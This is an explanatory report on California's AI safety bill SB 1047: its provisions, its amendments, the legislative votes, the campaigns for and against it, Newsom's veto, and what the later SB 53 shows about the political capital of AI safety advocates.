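# California's SB 1047 and the political capital of AI safety advocates

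## Political capital and the three readings of the SB 1047 fight

Senate Bill 1047, which the California legislature considered in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or the creation of a biological weapon. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Its most committed supporters were AI safety advocates, a group of researchers, campaigners and donors who think advanced AI could cause very large disasters and want laws to reduce that risk. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

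In *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, Lima-Strong (2025) describes what happened between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. Newsom convened a group of researchers to advise him on AI rules. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener's office then changed SB 53 to bring it closer to the report.

People cite this sequence for opposite lessons. Some think the first bill asked for too much. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, made roughly that case in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto. He advised advocates to break the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency requirements, and he bet that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible. SB 53 looks much like what he described.

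Others think the modest law needed the ambitious bill before it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the story from the supporters' side, had an answer to Ball: supporters had already watered SB 1047 down, the big technology companies had ignored the concessions, and nobody had shown that another cut would win over any opponent. A year later, the more modest SB 53 did win lukewarm support from a few of them. Lima-Strong reports that Meta and OpenAI, which had both opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step" and said it was "pleased", respectively, although neither had championed the bill and trade groups whose members include some of the big developers still asked Newsom to veto it.

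### What political capital consists of

The dispute is about political capital, meaning the goodwill, credibility, alliances and knowledge of an issue that let a group get later requests granted. Politicians and journalists use the phrase constantly but seldom define it, as Casey complained in *Defining Political Capital* (2008), a doctoral candidate's conference paper. In *'One is, after all, finite'* (2012), Bennister and Worthy still found that the concept had too little theory behind it. They observe that people tend to treat political capital like money, as a fixed stock that a leader can "spend, hoard, fritter or gamble".

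On that view, political capital is a fixed stock that can only shrink in a fight, so the SB 1047 fight must have reduced it, whatever the evidence shows. Bennister and Worthy argue that political capital wears away with time, but that a skilled politician can also use it to shape the surrounding conditions in ways that bring in more, and that bad events can reverse this process. Their argument is about political leaders. Advocates hold no office and cast no legislative votes, so their capital is mostly other people's readiness to act.

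Casey suggests treating political capital as a combination of other resources and measuring the parts where possible. For SB 1047, six parts are reasonably easy to observe, and each has a rough starting value in 2024.

Newsom had some willingness to regulate AI when he vetoed SB 1047. Hyperdimensional quotes his veto message, in which he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and notes that by his own count he signed 17 other AI bills from the same session. The bills he signed are more reliable evidence of his willingness than his statements.

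The final votes on SB 1047 were 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, according to Astral Codex Ten. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, written while the bill was pending, described a wave of legislators and regulators changing their minds about it within six months. But the politicians it lists as public opponents include two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, and a former interim mayor of San Francisco, none of whom could vote on the bill.

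Three allied organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA later backed it too. Astral Codex Ten cites a poll, worded jointly by supporters and opponents, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25. Among AI developers, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic moved towards support after amendments.

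The last stock is the opponents' money and organisation, which matters because the advocates' influence depends partly on the strength of the other side. In 2024 it consisted largely of lobbying and open letters. Reason mentions two letters, organised by the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and signed by over a hundred startups. Two years later the opponents' resources were much bigger. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that a network called Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It works through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. At state level, Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley companies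 and investors put at least $50 million into California's 2026 races. Some of that came from Airbnb and from a cryptocurrency billionaire, so it should not all be counted as money against AI safety laws.

### Spending, building and hardening

On the spending reading, the fight left AI safety advocates with less goodwill and influence than before. Leicht gave the clearest early statement of this view in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*. Advocates used to present AI safety law as common sense, useful if the risks proved real and harmless if they did not, and politicians of any party could back it with little political risk. After SB 1047, Leicht argued, every politician knew that such a bill meant a serious fight. Supporters had also stressed how mild the bill was, so lawmakers elsewhere could conclude from its failure in California that the case for even a minimal measure was weak.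 Leicht did not conclude that the strategy had been wrong from the start.

The building reading is that the fight created allies, expertise and familiarity that later laws drew on. People who had just lost the fight were the first to argue this. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that the bill had "inspired a national movement". The claim deserves a discount because people say such things after defeats. Astral Codex Ten argued more specifically that by publicly opposing the technology companies, AI safety advocates had removed a suspicion among many on the left that they were the companies' stooges. It cited sympathetic coverage in two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*, but admitted that the *Jacobin* article's author was already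 a committed ally.

On the hardening reading, the fight led opponents to organise and fund themselves against later AI safety laws. Leicht also made this argument, writing that "this was the easiest that AI safety policy was ever going to get" because in 2024 the safety side had an established network and its opponents did not. He expected somewhat organised opposition to meet any new bill in its early stages from then on. Some opponents already saw the fight as part of a longer campaign. Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA’s SB1047* called the veto a small victory in a larger war against a patchwork of state laws.

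The table sets out what one would expect to see after September 2024 if each reading were true.

| Stock | Spending | Building | Hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's willingness | Vetoes the next bill, or asks a higher price for signing | Signs a later bill on the same subject | Faces more pressure from donors |
| Legislators' votes | Fall | Hold or rise | Fall where members fear opponents' spending |
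| Allied organisations | Leave or go quiet | Return and bring others | No clear change |
| Public opinion | Support drops | Support holds or grows | No clear change |
| AI developers' positions | Early supporters withdraw | Some opponents soften | Opposition starts earlier and follows the issue to other states |
| Opponents' money and organisation | No clear change | No clear change | Grow and become permanent |

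The spending and building readings contradict each other when applied to the same actor, but one can be right about the governor and the other about the unions. The hardening reading is compatible with both, since the same fight can win over legislators and alarm donors. Even a single company can move in two directions. Meta described SB 53 as a positive step in 2025, but in 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio, a super PAC that Meta funds spent $2.6 million on California legislative campaigns to elect people receptive to "AI innovation".

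The remedy depends on which side's political capital changed. If advocates lost goodwill by asking for too much, they can ask for less next time and wait for it to recover. If their opponents now have a permanent budget for fighting such bills, they will use it against a modest bill too.

### The missing comparison

The proper test would compare California with a California where nobody had introduced SB 1047, which is impossible. Other states are poor substitutes because, as Leicht points out, many of the same organisations and experts are involved wherever people debate AI safety law, so the California fight will have affected those debates too.

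Too much else changed in the same two years to isolate the effect of the SB 1047 fight. AI systems became far more capable, and AI incidents drew more attention. A new administration took office in Washington with a light regulatory approach to AI, and Congress tried and failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) gives both as context for SB 53. Public feeling about AI also had new causes. Stan reports that in November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, a result that a bill defeated two years earlier is very unlikely to have caused. It is just as hard to trace the opponents' spending to the bill. Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Resentment of SB 1047 would explain that aim, but so would the large number of other state AI bills.

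Another possibility is that the drafting caused the trouble. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, think SB 1047 became so controversial partly because its first version contained arguably extraneous provisions, such as perjury penalties, and unfamiliar legal language that worried people who build on openly available models. If they are right, a better-drafted bill of the same ambition might have used less political capital.

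The most useful evidence is how the same people behaved before and after the SB 1047 fight. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, so two of SB 1047's three sponsors returned and a new one joined. The bill tracker LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, almost identical to the 29 to 9 for SB 1047. That counts against a collapse in support, but SB 53 was less demanding, so the similar vote could hide some loss of goodwill.

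Stated reasons are weaker evidence, because companies and governors choose their explanations with care. In a statement reproduced in the DeepLearning.AI article *The U.S.’s biggest state by population and economy*, Anthropic said that it endorsed SB 53 after considering "the lessons learned" from SB 1047. This is direct testimony that the earlier fight shaped a developer's position. Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 dealt only with the largest models, but he later signed SB 53, whose main duties also fall on the developers of the largest models.

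The text that SB 53 shares with SB 1047 is stronger evidence that the first bill influenced the second. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to SB 53 recast "safety and security protocols", the term in SB 1047, as "frontier AI frameworks". Both bills also protect whistleblowers and provide for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. This reuse shows that the work of 2024 saved labour in 2025, but it doesn't show that the fight over SB 1047 won votes.

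### How a California bill becomes law

California's legislature has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly. The legislator who carries a bill is its author. Its sponsors, unlike those in Congress, are outside groups that propose it and campaign for it. Committees in the bill's first house can amend or stop it before the whole house votes. If it passes, it goes through the same stages in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must approve the changes in a concurrence vote. If the houses cannot agree, three members from each look for a compromise, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*.

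An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. The governor can then sign it, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. According to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, he normally has 12 days to decide, but he gets longer for bills that reach him at the end of a session, so Newsom could hold SB 1047 for most of September. The legislature has 60 days to override a veto and needs two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had passed with 29 votes in the Senate, which was enough, and 49 in the Assembly, which was five short. Overrides are "extremely rare", according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*, so even a bill with enough votes would have been unlikely to survive a veto, and in practice the outcome depended on Newsom.

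### Frontier models and training compute

Both bills target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A statute needs a sharper line than "most capable", and legislators drew it with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, its parameters, over and over while it processes text or other data. A common approximation for language models is

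$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data comes out at about $10^{26}$ operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one above that figure.

Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more developers who are nowhere near the frontier. Lawmakers therefore added financial thresholds. SB 1047 gained a minimum training cost of $100 million, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

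Leicht predicted that the veto would damage the political prospects of compute thresholds, because opponents could now quote Newsom's objection to them. But the bill Newsom signed a year later included a compute threshold, so the damage was smaller than Leicht feared, at least in California.

### Timeline

The dates before 2024 come from *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, by the film's maker. Most of the SB 53 dates come from *Artificial intelligence models*, on the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

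- March 2023: Wiener is already having conversations about AI safety.
- September 2023: Wiener publishes an intent bill, an outline meant to attract sponsors.
- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- June 2024: An amendment adds the $100 million training-cost threshold.
- Late August 2024: The legislature passes SB 1047.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and announces an expert working group.
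- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- 28 May 2025: The Senate passes SB 53.
- June 2025: The working group publishes its final report.
- Summer 2025: A proposed moratorium on state AI laws fails in Congress.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- 12 September 2025: The Assembly passes SB 53, and the Senate agrees to its amendments the next day.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
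- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- June 2026: Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, loses a Democratic primary for Congress after Leading the Future spends more than $8.1 million against him.
- 9 September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent auditors of AI systems.
- 3 November 2026: Wiener wins Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in Congress over the candidate she had endorsed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026); at least nine business-backed Democrats win seats in the California legislature.

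## What SB 1047 required and what was bargained away

SB 1047 began with conversations in Wiener's San Francisco district, where many AI researchers live and work. He was discussing AI safety with people in the field almost a year before he introduced the bill. His intent bill of September 2023, SB 294 (the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act), imposed no duties, but it showed researchers, companies and possible sponsors what he had in mind for the 2024 session. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024.

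Wiener did not think a state was the ideal place for such a law. According to CalMatters (2024), he said he probably wouldn't have proposed the bill if Congress had regulated AI safety. But he said Congress was paralysed and had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s except the TikTok ban.

The three sponsors wanted the bill for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, brought technical and legal knowledge. Encode Justice brought young activists. Economic Security California Action had campaigned against concentrated corporate power. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group's director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a way to hold Big Tech accountable and let the public decide how critical technology benefits society.

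CalCompute was meant to provide computing power to startups, researchers and community groups that could not afford what the large companies have. An early version of *SB 1047* had the state's Department of Technology commission consultants to create it. By the end, the plan had shrunk to a 14-member consortium that would write a framework, and only if the legislature found money in a later budget. CalCompute let the bill offer something, at little expense, to people who had no particular fear of AI catastrophe.

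All three sponsors were on board before the fight became bitter, so the later campaign can't take credit for bringing them together.

### The final bill, step by step

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on additional data), with thresholds of $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would only have risen with inflation. A startup that spent $5 million fine-tuning someone else's model would therefore have had no duties as a developer, and no official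 could have imposed any later.

Most of the duties depended on the term "critical harm". The bill listed:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carries out, or gives precise instructions for, with mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- conduct by a model under limited human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with the same casualty or damage threshold;
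- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from software that included the model if the model had not materially contributed to the danger.

A developer's duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced adversaries, and be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. This shutdown duty didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its safeguards, its testing procedure and the conditions in which it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had followed them. It then had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and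 public safety, and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out.

Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Reasonable care is an old legal standard that roughly means doing what a sensible person would have done in the same position. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The bill was new in applying the duty to what a developer does before anyone gets hurt. A court could have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the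 protocols of other developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. Because of the comparison with other developers, the standard would have risen or fallen with industry practice.

The bill required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. An executive ranked chief technology officer or higher had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. The bill defined these as events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including theft of the model, a critical failure of its controls, and a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested.

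The bill barred retaliation against employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers, and to warnings about dangerous models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the June hearing, began with a recent open letter in which current and former staff of frontier AI companies asked for similar protection and described risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction.

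The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. A provider whose cluster had a theoretical capacity of at least $10^{20}$ operations per second had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, ask what the customer was doing, and be able to shut the work down. At full speed, a cluster with that capacity performs $10^{26}$ operations in about twelve days.

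The Attorney General would have enforced all this through civil lawsuits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders. Cloud providers and auditors would have faced much smaller fines, starting at $50,000.

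The bill's drafting still had flaws. Many duties extended to a covered model's "derivatives", including fine-tuned copies. But as written, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing the safeguards from an openly available model costs far less than that, so the definition excluded the cheap modifications that worried safety researchers most. This looks like a mistake, and it lends some support to Kohler and Klaus's view that part of the bill's trouble came from its drafting.

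### The amendments and who wanted them

Wiener amended the bill ten times, five in each house. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* dates the Senate versions to March, April and May, and the Assembly versions to June, July and August. In the early rounds, Wiener mostly responded to concerns from startups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify. In June he added the $100 million threshold to reassure smaller companies that the bill would not cover them. Open-source developers also feared they would need to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, so he limited the shutdown requirement to models under a developer's own control. Neither change ended the opposition from startups and open-source developers.

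The big concessions came on 15 August, as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Nathan Calvin explained each one in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He worked for one of the bill's sponsors and presented the changes as improvements, but the final text matches his description of the main ones.

**Amendments removed the Frontier Model Division.** Earlier versions of the bill created this new state office to oversee developers, with the power to charge them fees. According to Calvin, stakeholders had worried about institutional overhead. Three of the division's jobs moved to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors. The bill kept a Board of Frontier Models to approve that work and expanded the board from five members to nine. Anthropic was among those who had asked for the division's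 removal. Ari Kagan, a startup founder who had testified for the bill in July, told CalMatters that losing the division weakened the legislation, though he still wanted the bill to pass.

**The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury.** Developers had previously faced it for lying when they certified compliance. Startup founders and investors objected strongly to the provision, which let opponents say the bill could send programmers to prison. The certificates became "statements of compliance", subject to existing law on false documents. This removed an embarrassing argument against the bill, but none of the main groups that had made it became supporters.

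**The standard for developers changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".** Developers had complained that nobody could give assurance about every future use of a general-purpose model. Calvin gives a similar reason for the change, that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Some critics then argued that reasonable care was also too demanding. Supporters replied that the standard did not require certainty and that developers were already subject to it.

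**The amendments greatly narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred.** Earlier versions let the state seek penalties from a developer for breaking the rules even if the violation had caused no harm. The new text required actual harm or an imminent threat for most penalties, so a developer that skipped its safety tests without causing either would have paid little or nothing. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a dangerous release, but only under California's usual test for an injunction, which requires a threat of irreparable injury. This narrowing was Anthropic's most important request and probably the sponsors' biggest concession.

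Several smaller changes also favored developers. Wiener made the $10 million fine-tuning threshold permanent for the open-source community, and he removed a rule on uniform pricing after complaints from startups and larger companies. Contractors no longer needed their own whistleblowing systems.

The August package weakened the bill's enforcement provisions, but it made some other duties stricter, particularly on transparency. It required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, because there was no longer a Frontier Model Division to receive them in private. The guidance for auditors became binding regulation, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could be fined. The package also narrowed the exception for publicly available information to what an ordinary person could reasonably find, so the exception would not have covered a model that pieced together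 instructions for a weapon from obscure virology papers.

### What the concessions bought

Anthropic is the clearest case of concessions changing a position. In a July 2024 letter to Wiener, the company took the position "support if amended", which in Californian lobbying means that it would back the bill if he made stated changes. It asked him to drop the Frontier Model Division, cut back enforcement before harm, and remove the pricing rule and the customer checks for cloud providers. Wiener made most of these changes but kept the customer checks. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Because Anthropic had stated its conditions in advance and changed its position after most were met, it's hard to doubt that the amendments caused the change.

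Amodei added that he was not certain of this judgement, and the letter was not the formal endorsement the sponsors might have hoped for. It was probably most useful as evidence against the claim that a frontier developer could not tolerate the bill.

OpenAI publicly opposed the bill in the same week. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, a release copied by the Longterm Wiki, Wiener faulted the company's letter for not criticising a single provision. OpenAI's stated objection was that Congress, not California, should regulate AI safety. The amendments failed to win OpenAI over because no change short of abandoning the bill could have met that objection.

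The trade groups TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce also stayed opposed after August. They objected to particular clauses, but they also disliked making developers answer for what other people do with their models, and they preferred federal rules to state ones. Astral Codex Ten complained that the technology companies ignored the concessions, which is true of these groups but not of Anthropic. The amendments won over Anthropic because it wanted a different version of the bill, but they had no effect on organisations that wanted no bill. Wiener could have found out which opponents were open to a deal by asking each one to commit to a list of changes first.

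He at least kept his allies after the concessions. The three sponsors stayed, and Kagan's view that the bill was weaker but still worth passing seems to have been typical.

### The votes

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reproduces the legislature's history of the bill. The table adds counts of members who did not vote, mostly from LegiScan's *CA SB1047*.

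| Date in 2024 | Vote | Yes | No | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 May | Senate Appropriations Committee, to hold the bill for later review | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 | 3 |
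| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 | not listed |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 | 15 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, to accept the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The final tallies differ by one vote in each house from those in Astral Codex Ten, which gave 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Wiener's office also announced 49 to 15 on the day, and Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 that evening. The official Assembly count was 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the members on each side by name. Assembly members may add or change a vote later the same day if the result stays the same, so the other figures were probably correct when recorded. One member switching from Yes to No would turn 49 to 15 into 48 to 16. The official count was six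 votes short of the two thirds the Assembly needed to override a veto.

Opposition in the Senate grew from one No vote in May to nine in August, but the bill lost only two Yes votes. The number of senators who did not vote fell from seven to one, so most of the new opposition could have come from senators who had never supported the bill and only now voted against it.

Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) lists who took part in the Assembly committee's 8 to 0 vote in June. The three members who did not vote were all Republicans, and all three voted No in August. Of the eight who had voted Yes, six did so again and one, the Democrat Jacqui Irwin, switched to No. The eighth, Liz Ortega, is not recorded in the August vote or in the votes on neighbouring bills, so she was probably absent. Open States also records both Republicans as not voting in the Senate committee on 16 May, when five Democrats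 voted in favour.

Other Democrats besides Irwin resisted the bill. Seven Democrats and nine Republicans voted No in the Assembly, while two Republicans voted Yes. Another 15 members did not vote. A bill needs 41 Yes votes however few members oppose it, so not voting lets members withhold support without openly opposing the bill. The Assembly recorded 77 votes on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047, so at least 13 of the 15 were taking part in business that afternoon. Seven of those 13 were Democrats, so at least 14 Democrats declined to support a prominent bill by a senator of their own party.

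That is a limit on legislators' goodwill, but it's weak evidence that the bill's demands had used that goodwill up. The August text required less of developers than the May text and still drew more opposition, so the campaign against the bill probably explains the increase better than the bill's contents do. Members also hadn't turned against AI regulation in general. On the same afternoon, the Assembly voted 73 to 0 to pass SB 942, which requires large providers of generative AI to help people identify AI-made content.

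## The campaigns over SB 1047 and Governor Newsom's veto

By September 2024, venture capitalists, film stars, employees of AI companies and a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives had taken sides on SB 1047. The bill also divided the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work that modern AI depends on. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Descriptions of the bill ranged from "light-touch" to "authoritarian" (Brookings, 2024).

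### The opponents

The loudest opponents were investors. Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a commentary strongly in favour of the bill. In July, Y Combinator hosted an event where startup founders grilled Wiener. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a surprise appearance to attack the bill, White and Korte (2024) reported in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. The article also names the investors Garry Tan and Ron Conway as opponents. Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener in San Francisco politics.

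Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill too. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state government in the first half of 2024, though that sum also covered dozens of other policies. OpenAI's position was awkward because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the center's political arm sponsored SB 1047.

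The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, released an AI-generated rock song asking Newsom to "veto the chains that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Some well-known researchers gave the opposition scientific authority. Andrew Ng wanted the law to target harmful uses of AI, such as deepfake pornography, and leave the underlying models alone. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI", argued against the bill in *Fortune*. Her critics thought she should have disclosed that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI startup.

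On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives cited Li's article in a letter to Newsom opposing the bill. Zoe Lofgren led the group, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), and the others were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. They argued that methods for measuring AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill focused on hypothetical disasters while ignoring misinformation and deepfakes. Wiener made his largest amendments the same day, so they were probably responding to an earlier version of the bill.

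Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also wrote to the Speaker of the state Assembly and personally urged state legislators to vote No. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". These politicians probably made it easier for Democrats in Sacramento to withhold their votes. National politicians had reason to care about a state bill because, as Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out, California's rules on carbon emissions and privacy have long influenced policy elsewhere.

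### How the objections hold up

Supporters often said the opposition was arguing in bad faith. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) claimed that the industry simply did not want to be liable for harm, could not admit this, and so attacked versions of the bill that did not exist. Some of the objections did misdescribe the bill.

The worst of these claims was Y Combinator's, that developers could go to jail for "failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". Even the perjury penalty that Wiener removed in August would have applied only to deliberate lies, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse was never at risk of prosecution for it.

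Critics called the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models a "kill switch". Li wrote that the requirement would "devastate the open-source community". This worry was reasonable for the first version of the bill, but not after June, when Wiener limited the requirement to copies of a model under the developer's control.

The California Chamber of Commerce's *FLOOR ALERT*, which the business coalition sent to legislators after the August amendments, still complained about a kill switch. Its complaint in the same paragraph about requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities was better founded. The coalition predicted that these checks would drive customers away from American cloud companies, but offered no evidence.

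Liability was a more serious problem for open-source developers. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that a developer could run all the proper tests and still be liable if somebody else modified the model and caused harm. The business coalition went further and compared the bill to a law that would make engine designers "automatically liable" for any dangerous product built around their engine. This comparison was wrong because the bill required only reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety.

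Surman's worry remains, though. The bill required developers to consider before a release whether their model could cause a critical harm, and anyone who publishes a model's parameters knows that others can remove its safeguards. If a future version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, had been good enough at biology to help someone make a weapon, Meta might have had no lawful way to publish it. Supporters wanted this result, but the startups and academics who build on Llama would have lost a free model, and the $100 million threshold would not have protected them from that loss. The bill's flawed definition of derivatives also made it harder to know where Meta's responsibility ended.

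LeCun's view that the bill would kill open-source AI goes much further than this. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, argued the opposite, that the bill would make open models safer and developers more willing to use them.

OpenAI warned that businesses would leave California, according to Fortune (2024). But the bill applied to any developer that did business in the state, so a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would have had the same duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Even politicians who doubted the warning had reason to listen to it, because California's budget rises and falls with the incomes of wealthy people in the technology industry.

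The objection to regulating by size was much better. The business coalition argued that computing power and cost are poor measures of danger, so the bill would burden large harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. Supporters could reply that the threshold was meant to protect startups, and that the most capable models were also the most expensive. But developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, and dangerous abilities may then spread to models that cost far less than $100 million. No official could have lowered the dollar threshold, so the state could not have brought such a model under the bill.

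Some of the duties were also vague, although the coalition chose a poor example. It said that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign would have counted only if it did enough harm to meet the bill's very high thresholds. The coalition also asked a harder question, whether it can ever be reasonable to release a model if the developer can't rule out that someone will use it to make a weapon. The answer was yes, because the bill prohibited only an "unreasonable risk", but no court had ever decided how large a risk of a man-made epidemic is unreasonable. A developer would have had to guess, with only a handful of comparable companies to look at.

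Many opponents said that the federal government should handle the matter. This argument is strong in principle, because AI companies sell to the whole country and some of the dangers concern national security. The business coalition pointed out that a federal agency had published draft guidance on AI risks in July 2024, but such guidance is voluntary. KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) reports that Lofgren's committee had recently moved nine AI bills forward, but that no committee in Congress had passed anything similar in scope to SB 1047. In practice, legislators in Sacramento were therefore choosing between a state law and no law.

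The House Democrats' complaint that SB 1047 ignored deepfakes and misinformation was weaker. Other California bills dealt with those problems in the same session, and Newsom signed several of them.

### The supporters

Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited AI researchers in the world, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Bengio defended the bill in *Fortune*, where Li had attacked it. Hinton, who had left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, called the bill "a very sensible approach" and said he wanted legislation "with real teeth".

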